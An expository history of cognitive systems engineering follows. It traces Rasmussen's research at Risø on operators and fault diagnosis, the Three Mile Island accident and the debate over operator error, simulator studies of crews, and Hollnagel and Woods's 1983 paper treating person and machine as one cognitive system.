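# The origins of cognitive systems engineering: Rasmussen, Hollnagel, Woods and Three Mile Island

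## Human factors before 1979 and the early research at Risø

Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of people and machines as a single system that does cognitive work, such as noticing a change, working out what it means and choosing a response. Two psychologists, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, named it in the early 1980s. Much of the research behind it came from nuclear control rooms, where a few people look after a process they cannot see or touch.

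An operator in such a room rarely runs the plant by hand. Automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows near their set values. The operator watches meters, recorders and alarms, changes settings when the plant starts up or shuts down, and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. The hard part of the job comes rarely. After weeks of little but monitoring, the operator may have a few minutes to work out which of many possible faults is causing a large number of unfamiliar readings.

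Classical human factors, the discipline of adapting machines to human abilities and limits, already existed when nuclear power arrived. It took formal shape in the 1940s and 1950s, according to Aviation Today's *Human Factors and the Future* (2005), and most work on cockpit controls and displays still belongs to it. Its practitioners measured how far people reach, how fast they react and how accurately they read a dial, and designers built to those figures. They also had a method, called function allocation, for dividing tasks between people and machines. In 1951 a group under the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air traffic control that listed people as better at recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at speed, force, repetition and calculation. A designer could use the list to give each task to the better performer. In a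 highly automated plant, this method gives the machine every task that designers can specify in advance and leaves the operator with the rest.

People still disagree about whether cognitive engineering is a continuation of human factors or a revolutionary departure from it. Wilson, Helton and Wiggins (2012) describe both views in *Cognitive Engineering* and think the first is probably closer to the history. The Danish work complicates the question because it began among electronics engineers who were trying to solve a different problem.

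### From instruments to operators

Risø, near Roskilde, was Denmark's national establishment for research into the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Its Electronics Department worked on the instruments of its research reactors. *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (Kant, 2016) lists the first reports that Jens Rasmussen, an engineer in the department, wrote with colleagues in 1962 and 1963. These reports deal with failure data for electronic equipment and the gain in safety from duplicate instrument channels.

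The basic arithmetic behind such reports is simple. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function over a given period. To calculate it, an analyst breaks the system down into components whose failure rates are known from wide use. The analyst multiplies the components' probabilities of working if all of them have to work, or their probabilities of failing if any one of several channels is enough. For example, two independent channels that are each out of action one per cent of the time are out together only 0.01 per cent of the time.

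In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) recalled that the group then compared its results with accident records, and that the comparison "rapidly" turned the group's attention to the interface between people and machines. The early papers support this account, but the shift may have been less rapid than he recalled, since the earliest of his own reports on operators that he cited in 1969 date from 1968.

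In *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, Rasmussen (1969) reviewed 29 accidents with major consequences that the journal *Nuclear Safety* had reported between 1959 and 1965. Fifteen had happened at reactors, nine at plants for the chemical treatment of radioactive material, and five in hot cells, the shielded chambers in which people handle radioactive sources. Human actions had started about three quarters of them, but simple slips, such as operating the wrong switch, mattered in only three, presumably because designers had expected slips and guarded against them. Most of the accidents began during commissioning, experiments, maintenance or other departures from routine. Only about five arose in routine operation, all started by technical failures. Rasmussen judged that in nearly every case the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had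 known what state the plant was in.

In about a third of the accidents, somebody had not followed a prescribed procedure. Rasmussen did not blame indiscipline, because skilled operators will cut steps from a procedure that guards against a rare danger and is a nuisance the rest of the time. Since plants employ operators for their adaptability, he wanted designers to try giving them better information before managers tried stricter rules.

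Rasmussen also compared his findings with about a hundred air accidents. Aircraft have no equivalent of a reactor's automatic shut-down, but the pattern was much the same, with trouble concentrated in complex situations such as landing in bad weather. In a British reporting system that logged elementary faults as well as accidents, human failures accounted for only 10 per cent. He concluded from the gap between this figure and his own three quarters that designers foresee human failures less well than technical ones, so human failures more often grow into serious accidents.

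The numbers are small, and Rasmussen warned that the classification relied on subjective judgement. The conclusion that operators would have coped had they known the plant's state also comes from accounts written afterwards, when that state was known. But his case for keeping an operator does not depend on the count. Designers cannot foresee every condition a plant may get into, and, as Kant adds, extra equipment to protect against every very rare fault may cost too much. Someone has to handle the situations the design does not cover, and that person needs information about the plant that is never needed in normal operation.

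Rasmussen illustrated the difficulty with a story from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande, mapping a patch of sky for the second time, found that one star had moved. Because stars should not move like that, he crossed out the first observation and put a question mark beside the second, and so failed to recognize the planet Neptune. Rasmussen thought that operators similarly doubt an instrument when it shows something improbable and dangerous.

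### How technicians find faults

To design better displays, the group needed to know how people diagnose faults in practice. Reactor operators were hard to study because real diagnostic problems are rare, and operators must work at the plant's pace when one occurs. Rasmussen's group instead studied technicians in an electronics maintenance shop. They chose technicians known as efficient fault-finders, gave them faulty television receivers, oscilloscopes and multichannel analysers, and tape-recorded them thinking aloud, which produced records that researchers call verbal protocols. Each device resembled a plant in having several subsystems that work together, and each had a display from which a person could in principle deduce roughly where the fault lay.

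In the thirty preliminary cases that Rasmussen reported in 1969, the technicians used the display for little more than picking out a subsystem, even when its features pointed closely to the fault and they had mentioned those features aloud. They then followed a routine, first trying what experience favoured, such as replacing a vacuum tube, and then comparing voltages and waveforms with normal values. They did little reasoning from the physics of the circuit. A textbook diagnostician would instead reason from the symptoms to the faults that could produce them and choose each test to eliminate as many of those faults as possible. With 64 equally likely faults, tests that halve the number remaining each time need only six steps.

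Rasmussen and Goodstein (1972), in *Experiments on data presentation to process operators in diagnostic tasks*, reported that the technicians rapidly judged one reading after another as good or bad. They seemed to remember only the judgement and did not go back to the reading. When something in the data suggested a familiar routine, they switched to it, although other information in plain view showed that the routine would be inefficient or that a short cut might exist. If they got stuck, they repeated the routine more carefully instead of returning to the original symptoms. They found the fault by their standard methods even in cases that the experimenters had designed around an obvious short cut.

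The routines look wasteful if judged by the number of decisions, but Rasmussen and Goodstein did not see them as poor reasoning. They save time and put little load on memory, which matters to someone who also has to keep track of the circuit, the measuring points and the overall plan. By 1976 Rasmussen and a colleague, A. Jensen, had analysed forty protocols in detail. Rasmussen (1976) reported in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* that people considered the available information carefully, in the light of how the system worked, when further observations were unpleasant or risky to make. In an ordinary workshop another measurement is easy to make, so technicians took more measurements instead of reasoning this way.

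Rasmussen and Goodstein wrote that the routines were efficient "except in very infrequent cases", but those rare cases are most of the problem for a reactor. It is also less certain how far the finding applies to reactors. A reactor fault can get worse while the operator thinks, unlike a fault in a television set, and an operator can often leave finding the cause until later, whereas a repairer has to find it. Goodstein, Pedersen and colleagues (1974), in *The Operator's Diagnosis Task under Abnormal Operating Conditions in Industrial Process Plant*, turned this difference into a sequence: the operator judges what could go wrong and how soon, adjusts whatever will hold it off, and only then looks for the failure. For example, cutting the energy input will check a rising temperature whether the cause is lost load or poor cooling.

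The group also recorded operators talking as they started up conventional power stations, and found the recordings hard to analyse. The operators reported what state the plant was in and what they were doing, but hardly ever how they had reached a conclusion. They seldom quoted instrument readings. They mentioned little planning and seemed to know where to look, which Rasmussen called "process feel". He took the gaps to mean that much skilled work consists of routines that people cannot put into words. He conceded that the gaps might only reflect the difficulty of talking for a long time while working, and he wanted to check the recordings with other experimental methods. He based a first version of what became the decision ladder on the steps that operators did mention.

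Vicente (2001), in *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979*, counts both field studies among the department's influential work because researchers observed professionals doing representative tasks in representative settings. He also includes analyses of more than 645 reports of human error in the nuclear and aviation industries, and the group's experience with a prototype digital console.

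The console stood at DR 2, one of Risø's research reactors. It was part of a wider trial of digital computers in process plants. According to Goodstein's *Experimental computer-controlled instrumentation system for the research reactor DR2*, the trial covered reliability and safety, process control, and communication with the operator. Computer displays of the period commonly listed plant data as text and digits. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought these lists were a bad substitute for the old panels in many conditions. They said that operators normally judge where a meter's pointer stands rather than read the meter, and that a well-arranged group of meters forms a pattern that also shows where in the plant the readings come from.

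They therefore put five pictures on three cathode-ray tubes and drew most of the data as positions and shapes. When the computer detected a change of status, a bell sounded, a window for the affected subsystem blinked and a line of text appeared. The operator then called up a picture of that subsystem and compared it with a remembered normal pattern. To get an exact figure, the operator had to point at the picture with a light pen. The designers added this step deliberately so that operators would look at a good part of the process before reading a number. This made it harder to seize on one familiar but irrelevant instrument, as the technicians tended to do.

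The console only displayed information; operators still controlled the reactor from the existing control room. Rasmussen had also argued in 1969 that the new displays could not be tested fairly until operators had formed habits with them, because the danger came from habits. When he and Goodstein wrote in 1972, the reactor's staff had not yet begun using the console for start-ups and shut-downs, so their paper explains the reasons for the design but does not report how well it worked.

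### A fast processor and a slow one

In both field studies, skilled people handled a great deal of information quickly but could say little about how they did it. This was hard to reconcile with George Miller's 1956 paper, which had put the number of items a person can handle at about seven. Miller had noticed that this limit fits badly with everyday life, in which people recognise hundreds of faces. Rasmussen (1974), in *The human data processor as a system component*, proposed that laboratory tasks and everyday life draw on two different systems.

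The conscious processor resembles a digital computer. It works one step at a time, has little capacity, and handles new situations by reasoning and improvising. The subconscious processor, which Rasmussen called the main one, resembles an analogue computer that works on many signals in parallel. It recognises patterns, controls movement, and contains a running model of the body and its surroundings. Because this model predicts what will happen next, a person can act faster than feedback from the senses would allow. Perception keeps the model up to date. When the model does not match the world, or when no model fits the situation, an interrupt activates the conscious processor.

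As people learn a task, the fast system takes over work from the slow one. A new driver has to think about the clutch, the throttle and when to change gear, while an experienced driver thinks about the next meeting and turns their attention back to the road only when another car does something unexpected.

The same arrangement produces slips, because the fast system carries on with a practised sequence after conditions have changed, and the interrupt comes late or not at all. Rasmussen's example was a driver who enters a familiar part of town by an unfamiliar road and makes mistakes at corners passed a hundred times before. In control rooms he had seen operators respond correctly to a frequent warning signal without consulting the instruments, even giving different responses to the same signal at different stages of a start-up. He reasoned that the usual response would come just as readily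 when a different fault set off the signal. Conscious control can also cause trouble. Danes who tried to recall the code of a bicycle lock they had opened for years found that they could no longer open it, and did better by thinking of something else.

Rasmussen opened the report with several paragraphs from Xavier de Maistre, an eighteenth-century French writer who divided human beings into a soul and a beast. In the passage, the beast makes toast while the soul daydreams, and burns its fingers on tongs heated by a fallen log. Kant treats this passage as the key basis of the model. That seems too strong, because most of the argument draws on Miller's puzzle, the physiology of perception and comparisons with computers. Rasmussen himself called the model a very crude sketch, meant to guide reading and experiments. The model can plausibly explain a slip after it happens, but it cannot predict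 how often slips will occur.

Rasmussen gave designers unusual advice. He wanted them to show everything that might help, including redundant information, provided that it formed a picture the fast system could take in at a glance. Engineers commonly held that modern plants produced so much data that designers should cut it down, and human factors work on conventional control rooms, as Rasmussen described it, was mostly about arranging meters and choosing good knobs and dials. He also wanted designers to plan the data processing of operator and instruments as one integrated system. This was close to the later idea of a joint cognitive system, although he still spoke, like the engineers around him, of a man-machine system with a human component.

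The two processors also explained why the group's original arithmetic did not work for people, who can redefine their own tasks as a resistor or pump cannot. In *Notes on human factors problems in process plant reliability and safety prediction* (Taylor and Rasmussen, 1976), Rasmussen described a power-station operator instructed to disconnect load, and so save the generator, whenever the frequency meter fell below 58 cycles per second. An operator who has only ever seen such readings from a faulty meter may reasonably recalibrate the meter instead, and lose the generator. Rasmussen wrote that this happened during the American blackout of 1965.

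Analysts at the time predicted human reliability by splitting a job into small subtasks, looking up an error rate for each and adjusting it for stress or fatigue. Rasmussen objected that a person may perform the same outward task by trained reflex on an ordinary day and by slow reasoning in an emergency, and that error rates from the first case can't be used to predict errors in the second. He thought reliability could be predicted only for familiar tasks that operators performed or rehearsed often. For other tasks, he recommended automatic protection against the dangerous states that designers could define, and designing the operators' work so that they could check the effect of an action and reverse it.

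## Three Mile Island and the study of operators in emergencies

On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, lost so much cooling water that a large part of its core was uncovered and badly damaged. Signs of the leak reached the control room within minutes, but the crew did not stop it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, delivered its report on 30 October. Its investigators could reconstruct the morning in detail, partly because Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had installed a data recorder for the start-up and left it in place.

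### The accident from the control room

In a plant of this kind, pumps circulate water under high pressure in a loop between the reactor and the steam generators. There, heat from the reactor boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, is connected to the loop and keeps its pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high. No instrument showed how much water covered the core, so operators judged how much was in the loop from the level in the pressurizer.

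At 36 seconds past four in the morning the feedwater pumps stopped, and the turbine shut down automatically two seconds later. The reactor water grew hotter and expanded, and the rising pressure opened the relief valve. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, although fission products kept giving off about 6 per cent of the earlier heat. Up to this point the plant had worked as designed. The relief valve should have closed again at 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the panel showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was now off, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut, as it normally would have.

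An operator saw that three emergency feedwater pumps were running, but he missed two lights showing that a valve was closed on each line. The closed valves kept the water from getting through. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, found the closed valves and opened them after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it gave the crew a second problem to think about.

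Meanwhile the pressure in the loop was falling while the level in the pressurizer rose. At two minutes the low pressure automatically started two large emergency pumps, which poured about 1,000 gallons a minute into the loop. About two and a half minutes later the other operator, Edward Frederick, shut off one pump and cut the flow from the second to less than 100 gallons a minute. He did this because operators were trained to keep the loop from "going solid", or filling completely with water, which makes the pressure hard to control and can damage the system. The loop appeared nearly full on the level gauge, but it was losing water through the relief valve, and at about five and a half minutes the remaining water began to boil. Steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising as the loop emptied. The crew responded by draining off more water.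 The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had not cut back the emergency pumps.

More than a hundred alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust said later. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off scale. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

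The best clue that the valve was open was the temperature of the pipe that drained it. One emergency procedure gave 200 degrees Fahrenheit as the sign of an open valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230 degrees, and the recorded temperatures reached 285. But one of the valves had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the pipe often ran at close to 200 degrees. Zewe also knew that the relief valve had opened at the start and expected the pipe to take some time to cool. The power-station operator in Rasmussen's 1976 example had distrusted the frequency meter for a similar reason.

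At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building. The temperature and pressure in the building rose. Soon after 5:00, the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared that the shaking would break the pumps or the pipes, so they turned off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. This protected the equipment but ended the forced flow of water through the core.

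George Kunder, an engineer who had arrived at 4:45, had never seen the pressurizer level so high with the pressure so low. Shortly after six he joined a telephone conference in which Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative at the site, asked whether the crew had closed the block valve, a backup for the relief valve. The crew closed it at 6:22. In his testimony, Frederick gave two other explanations for closing it, that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested it and that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Nearly another hour passed before the crew turned the emergency pumps back up.

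### Operator error or missing information

The President's Commission wrote that mechanical malfunctions had started the accident and "a combination of human errors" had made it much worse. In a passage that Physics Today reprinted, it called inappropriate operator action the major factor. In the same passage, it listed poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and concluded that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". People could therefore quote the report to blame either the operators or the conditions they worked under.

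On the first reading, the operators made mistakes that better training and clearer procedures would have prevented. Much of the official response reflected this view. A National Academies panel, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had asked for advice on research, later described the response as better training, more plant-specific simulators, revised emergency procedures, control room reviews, and new displays of the most important safety measurements. The control room reviews and new displays show that the regulator and the industry did not attribute the accident entirely to the operators.

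Researchers at Risø favoured the second interpretation. In *Multilevel Flow Modelling of Process Plant for Diagnosis and Control*, Lind (1982) wrote that the operators did not know what was going on in the plant "and could not be expected to know". The control room displayed readings from individual sensors, and the operators had to work out what these meant for the plant as a whole. Lind thought computers had made this worse, because engineers had used them to automate more of the plant without making its workings clearer to the operator.

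Classical human factors research already included a version of this argument. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes early cockpit research by Fitts and others, which found that pilots misread instruments and operated the wrong controls in predictable ways because of how designers had arranged them. The hidden indicators and the valve light at Three Mile Island fit that pattern well, but the pressurizer level does not. The level really was rising, and the crew read the gauge correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a clearer dial would not have helped them.

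An earlier incident helps in judging between the two readings. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. An official at the regulator and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power utility, raised similar concerns. According to the President's Commission, none of these warnings reached the utilities as advice for operators.

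In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) propose a neutral observer criterion: judging an action by what similar practitioners would have done in the same situation, without knowing how it turned out. By this standard, the Davis-Besse incident is strong evidence that the crew at Three Mile Island was not unusually incompetent. It is weaker evidence about how to prevent such accidents. Both crews worked with the same supplier's reactors and may have learned the same rule about the pressurizer, in which case better training might have prevented both crews' mistakes. The Davis-Besse crew's quicker recovery also suggests that operators could sometimes find an open valve with the equipment they had.

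Woods and colleagues go further and argue that "human error" is a judgement people make once they know the outcome, so an investigation should begin with the error instead of ending there. They recognise that standards are still needed. Anyone who calls a decision bad has to say what a good one would have been, and written procedures often do not provide the answer because they leave out the conflicts and uncertainties of the actual work.

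### A fundamental surprise

The accident shook the industry more than its physical consequences would explain. To account for this, both the National Academies panel and Woods and colleagues used a distinction between situational and fundamental surprise from Zvi Lanir, an Israeli analyst of intelligence failures. Lanir illustrated it with a story, probably untrue, about the lexicographer Noah Webster, who came home early and found his wife in the arms of a servant. "You surprised me," said his wife. Webster replied that she had astonished him. Her surprise was situational because she had lacked only the time of his return, while his was fundamental because he had to reconsider his whole view of his marriage.

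Woods and colleagues argue that the nuclear industry had seen its plants as purely technical systems and had prepared for large equipment failures. At Three Mile Island, several small failures combined with actions that seemed sensible to the people taking them, and the industry had not planned for such a combination.

Lanir's term "fundamental surprise" fits the accident even though there was evidence that it should have been expected. The Reactor Safety Study, a large analysis of accident risks commissioned by the US government and published in 1974, had found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which regulators concentrated, and could have the same consequences. American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident, and the President's Commission calculated from the study that an accident like this one should have been expected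 within that time. A situational surprise comes from a missing fact, but the regulator had the facts and made little use of them.

The National Academies panel thought that the industry had learned only part of the lesson and had gone back to "purely technical solutions to human problems". It wanted research on management, organisation and regulation as well as on control rooms. The panel had been appointed to recommend research and so was likely to call for more, but it specifically warned that improvements to the control room could fail if nobody examined the organisation that ran it.

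### Watching crews in simulators

Training simulators let researchers study emergencies without waiting for real ones. A full-scope simulator reproduces a plant's control room and connects it to a computer model of the plant, so instructors can produce a fault whenever they like. Because observers know what the fault is, they can compare it with what the crew believes is wrong.

In 1979 David Woods finished a doctorate in cognitive psychology at Purdue University, on perception and attention, and joined the research centre of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer. He worked there on control room interfaces until 1988.

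In the year after the accident, observers watching crews in a full-scope simulator noticed that one operator would walk over to the reactor's displays at the right moment, although they could see nothing that had prompted him. When they asked the operators why, they got only vague answers. He was responding to the sound of the mechanical counters that showed the position of the control rods. The counters clicked whenever the rods moved, so unexpected clicking meant that something was happening in the reactor. Nobody had designed them as an alarm, and an engineer who replaced them with a silent screen would have removed a signal without knowing it existed. Rasmussen's recordings in power stations had also left some of what operators did unexplained.

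Woods and colleagues report that, across several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies, when crews misunderstood what was happening, corrections came mostly from people with a fresh point of view. Those already working on the problem tended to explain away new evidence or fail to notice it, which psychologists call fixation. Fixation usually begins with an assessment that was reasonable when the crew made it, and Woods and colleagues count Three Mile Island as an example. The closing of the block valve fits the pattern of correction by a newcomer if the idea to close it came from Rogers or the incoming supervisor, but not if the crew closed it because they had run out of other things to try.

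Fixation is easier to diagnose afterwards than to avoid. Some strange readings are false alarms, and an operator who follows up every strange reading may never form a coherent picture of the plant. Possible remedies include bringing in a newcomer or having part of the team assess the situation separately.

The simulators also showed the limits of written procedures. Woods and colleagues describe a type of fault for which crews had a correct procedure, but its early symptoms resembled those of another fault with its own procedure. Crews had to notice that the timing of events did not fit and then reason beyond the written steps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later studied up to eleven crews from each of two plants to examine how much operators still need to diagnose a situation when following detailed instructions.

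In *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982) found that experienced operators generally made their first correct response sooner, and with less variation, in a simulator than in a plant. Crews in a simulator may be more likely to expect trouble than a plant crew at four in the morning. Simulator studies are therefore better evidence of how people reason about a fault than of how quickly they would deal with it.

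### Hollnagel and the Nordic projects

Erik Hollnagel came to the subject through Risø. Hollnagel (1979) was a short report on research methods for a joint Nordic project on control room design. The project ran experiments on a research simulator. Unlike a training simulator, a research simulator need not copy a particular plant, so experimenters can use it to test control rooms that nobody has built.

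*Notes on human performance analysis* (Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, 1981) set out how to combine evidence from simulators with evidence from real plants. Routine incident reports were plentiful, but they usually gave enough detail to analyse only the first human error in a chain of events. Interviews after an incident produced much more detail. The paper drew on an American study by Richard Pew and colleagues, who had recorded, for each critical decision, what information was available and what the operator believed, intended and expected to happen. In a research simulator, experimenters could also ask operators to think aloud, then replay the session and have them comment on what they had done.

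The analyst first arranged the fragments of evidence along a time line, keeping to the operators' own words, and then translated this account into the terms of a theory of decision making. The analyst next compared many such accounts to find a typical pattern of performance, and inferred from it the strategies and mental models that operators brought to the job. Hollnagel and colleagues did not want to score operators, because a score does little to explain why someone made a mistake. But the later stages depend heavily on the analyst's skill, as they acknowledged. Two analysts might infer different mental models from the same recording.

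A larger Nordic programme followed from 1981 to 1985. Goodstein (1985), in *Computer Aided Operation of Complex Systems*, put the total effort at about 40 person-years, shared among Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. By then Hollnagel was at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, while Rasmussen remained at Risø. Their part of the programme used a small simulator to test displays that showed flows of mass and energy instead of the usual diagrams of pipes and pumps. With training and practice, people learned to find and use this less familiar information.

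### Did the field begin with the accident?

The work that led to cognitive systems engineering began before Three Mile Island, although histories of the field often start with the accident. Rasmussen's review of accidents appeared in 1969, ten years earlier, and his group had published most of its early research on technicians, operators and displays by 1976. Control rooms were also being studied outside Denmark. The National Academies panel's references include a 1977 Aerospace Corporation study on the design of nuclear control rooms and its effect on operators. The Nordic programme of 1981 built on earlier cooperation, so it was not solely a result of the accident.

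The accident had a much clearer effect on the scale of the work, especially in the United States. The National Academies panel records that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission started a human factors research programme with support from the Department of Energy's laboratories. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the utilities, expanded its own programme, and some utilities hired human factors specialists. As plant-specific simulators spread, researchers had more places to observe crews. In 1980 specialists from several disciplines met at Columbia Falls in Maine for the first of a series of conferences on human error.

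Three Mile Island also gave the Risø researchers an example that every reactor engineer knew. In a 1982 paper presented at a reactor safety meeting in Chicago, Lind used the accident to argue for displays based on ideas that Rasmussen had drawn partly from recordings in power station control rooms. Such ideas were slow to enter practice. As late as 1994, Woods and colleagues complained that fifteen years of research on error had had "remarkably little impact" on industry and regulators.

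American and Danish researchers were already working together by then. In the same paper, Lind refers to 1982 joint work by Hollnagel and Woods on "cognitive" systems in which an operator and a computer cooperate to run a plant.

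## Hollnagel and Woods's 1983 paper and the break with human factors

Hollnagel and Woods began working together in 1979, the year of the accident. Hollnagel, a psychologist and former computer programmer, was then a research fellow at Risø. Their joint paper first came out as a Risø report in 1981 or 1982. Hollnagel and Lind's *Self-reference as a problem in the control of complex systems* (1982) gives both dates, 1982 in the text and 1981 in the references. The *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies* published the paper in 1983. The same journal, by then called the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, reprinted it in 1999 as *Cognitive systems engineering*. *SRE, CSE, and the safety boundary* (2020), a blog post for software engineers, dates the field from this paper.

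The paper's subtitle, *New wine in new bottles*, echoes a saying in the Gospels that new wine goes into new bottles because it bursts old ones. The wine is presumably the study of thinking at work, and the old bottle is human factors. If so, Hollnagel and Woods meant that designers could not simply add a chapter on thinking to the existing handbooks.

### From mental work to a single system

The argument came as supervisory control was spreading, which left operators with less to do by hand and more to work out. In 1982 Hollnagel and Lind repeated a 1975 description of the job as 99 per cent boredom and one per cent terror. They thought good knobs and dials were no longer enough, because operators also need help with thinking during the moments of terror.

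Hollnagel and Woods argued that the traditional study of man-machine systems focused mainly on the physical and physiological level, such as reach, eyesight and reaction time. They proposed studying these systems at the level of cognitive functions instead. They also rejected the assumption that an analyst can take a man-machine system apart by mechanistic principles.

The break with human factors depends mostly on the claim that a person and a machine together have abilities and weaknesses that neither has separately. If operators' work has become mental, designers should study how operators think. But a psychologist could accept that and still study the operator alone, as a component with a limited memory. Hollnagel and Woods also needed the claim about joint abilities and weaknesses to justify studying the person and machine as a single unit.

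Three Mile Island is an example of such a weakness, because the evidence that the relief valve was open was spread across several instruments and the crew's knowledge of the plant. An analyst who tested the instruments and the operators separately could have found most of the instruments accurate and the operators competent, without discovering that operators using those instruments would miss an open valve.

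### What counts as a cognitive system

Hollnagel and Woods define a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions. A longer definition in the reprint, quoted by John Flach, a researcher in the field, in a blog post, *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, adds that the system pursues goals, manipulates symbols, and uses rules of thumb about the world for guidance. It can look at a problem in more than one way, and it is "concept driven" as well as "data driven", which means that its own ideas guide what it does along with incoming data. Hollnagel and Woods wrote that people obviously meet these conditions, that machines do so "potentially if not actually", and that the man-machine system as a whole certainly does.

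The condition about self-knowledge is the hardest to apply to a machine, and Hollnagel and Lind tried to make it precise. A system is self-referential if it uses a model of itself when it deals with other systems, so that it can recognise, for example, when a message refers to it. It is self-reflective if it also learns about itself from how others react and adjusts its behaviour. A thermostat does neither, and responds to feedback by a fixed rule that it cannot change. Hollnagel and Lind thought that control systems needed to be self-reflective and that people would have to build this into them, since machines would not develop it by themselves. They mainly hoped to make other people aware of the problem, and did not offer a design.

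So in 1983 the claim that machines are cognitive systems was largely about machines that nobody had built. Hollnagel (1984), in *Inductive and deductive approaches to modelling of human decision making*, nevertheless summarised the paper as a proposal to treat people and machines as "functionally equivalent cognitive systems". He thought that researchers, including cognitive psychologists, had mostly described people in terms that suited machines, and he wanted terms that would suit both. From the proposal he derived two assumptions about any decision maker. The first is that its behaviour follows consistently from earlier events and that it reasons about causes itself. The second is that its decisions aim to bring about an intended state of the world. The second assumption is more plausible for an operator than for a pump controller, because the controller's goals are its designer's.

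### The operator's model and the machine's image

Most people who studied control rooms accepted that an operator has a mental model of the machine. Hollnagel and Woods added that the machine has an "image" of the operator, which is usually whatever the designer assumed about the user. The image in the valve light at Three Mile Island, for example, was of an operator who would remember during an emergency that the light showed the power to the valve and not the valve's position. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to match the image to the user's cognitive characteristics as well as the physical ones. They described how the new approach could help, from the first analysis of the mental tasks to the final evaluation of the design.

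Hollnagel and Lind divided these images into three levels. On the first, physical level, a guitar maker assumes that the player is right-handed, has five fingers on each hand and is reasonably strong. A traffic light also depends on functional assumptions, since it works only if drivers can tell the colours apart and follow a rule. On the third level, a machine would have to treat both the person and itself as cognitive systems, as people do in conversation. Hollnagel and Lind placed human factors on the second level and thought that few machines had reached the third. This view of human factors was more generous than the 1983 paper's, because following a rule about colours is already a mental task.

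They also argued that the second level could never be enough. A designer on that level treats the operator as a machine with limited capacities. If that were all operators were, engineers could automate all of an operator's work. Plants still employ operators because engineers can't do this, so the description must be wrong.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because Hollnagel and Lind themselves said that some functions resist automation because the plant is too complex to describe in the language engineers have. That is a limit on engineers' knowledge, and it would exist whatever operators were like. Their advice to designers does not depend on the argument, since a display made for someone who follows rules will be of little use when no rule applies.

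### Cognitive engineering and the two readings of the name

Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, used the similar name "cognitive engineering" for a different enterprise. In a 1986 chapter that Flach quotes, Norman called it a type of applied cognitive science, distinct from cognitive psychology, cognitive science and human factors. He wanted to find the principles of human action that matter for design, and to devise systems that are pleasant to use, even fun. His approach was to apply what scientists knew about the mind to computers and other devices that people found hard to use. Hollnagel and Woods instead started from the person and the machine as one unit, and from the kind of plant in which a misunderstanding can be dangerous.

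The people involved did not always distinguish between the two. Wilson and colleagues quote Woods and Emilie Roth's definition of cognitive engineering as "an applied cognitive science" that draws on cognitive psychology to guide design. That is very close to Norman's description.

The longer name, cognitive systems engineering, is ambiguous too, as Hollnagel pointed out in a 2017 blog post that Flach quotes. It can mean systems engineering from a cognitive point of view, which Hollnagel wrote as C(SE). An engineer who reads it this way designs the plant as before, but allows for the operators' memory and attention in the parts that involve them. It can also mean the engineering of cognitive systems, or (CS)E, in which the engineer designs the person and the machine together as one system. Flach is sure that Hollnagel and Woods meant the second, and complains that many people practise the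 first. Their definition supports him, since they were more confident that it fitted the whole man-machine system than the machine alone.

### From symbols to control

The phrase about manipulating symbols in the 1983 definition reflects a view that many researchers in artificial intelligence then held, that thinking consists of operating on symbols according to rules, as a computer program does. The phrase is odd coming from Hollnagel, because his 1982 paper with Lind had cited Herbert Simon, a leading proponent of this view, as an example of the mechanistic philosophy that dominated psychology. Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*, traces Hollnagel's criticism of the information-processing view of the mind to papers from the 1970s.

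In their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*, Hollnagel and Woods redefined a cognitive system without mentioning symbols. The new definition, as Bade quotes it, covers any system that can learn from experience and change what it does to reach "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is a measure of disorder, so a system with anti-entropic ends keeps something in order that would otherwise drift or fall apart, as an operator does by holding a reactor's temperature steady. The definition does not specify what happens inside the system. In a passage quoted on the blog that carries *SRE, CSE, and the safety boundary*, Hollnagel and Woods wrote that understanding what a joint cognitive system does, and why, matters more than explaining how.

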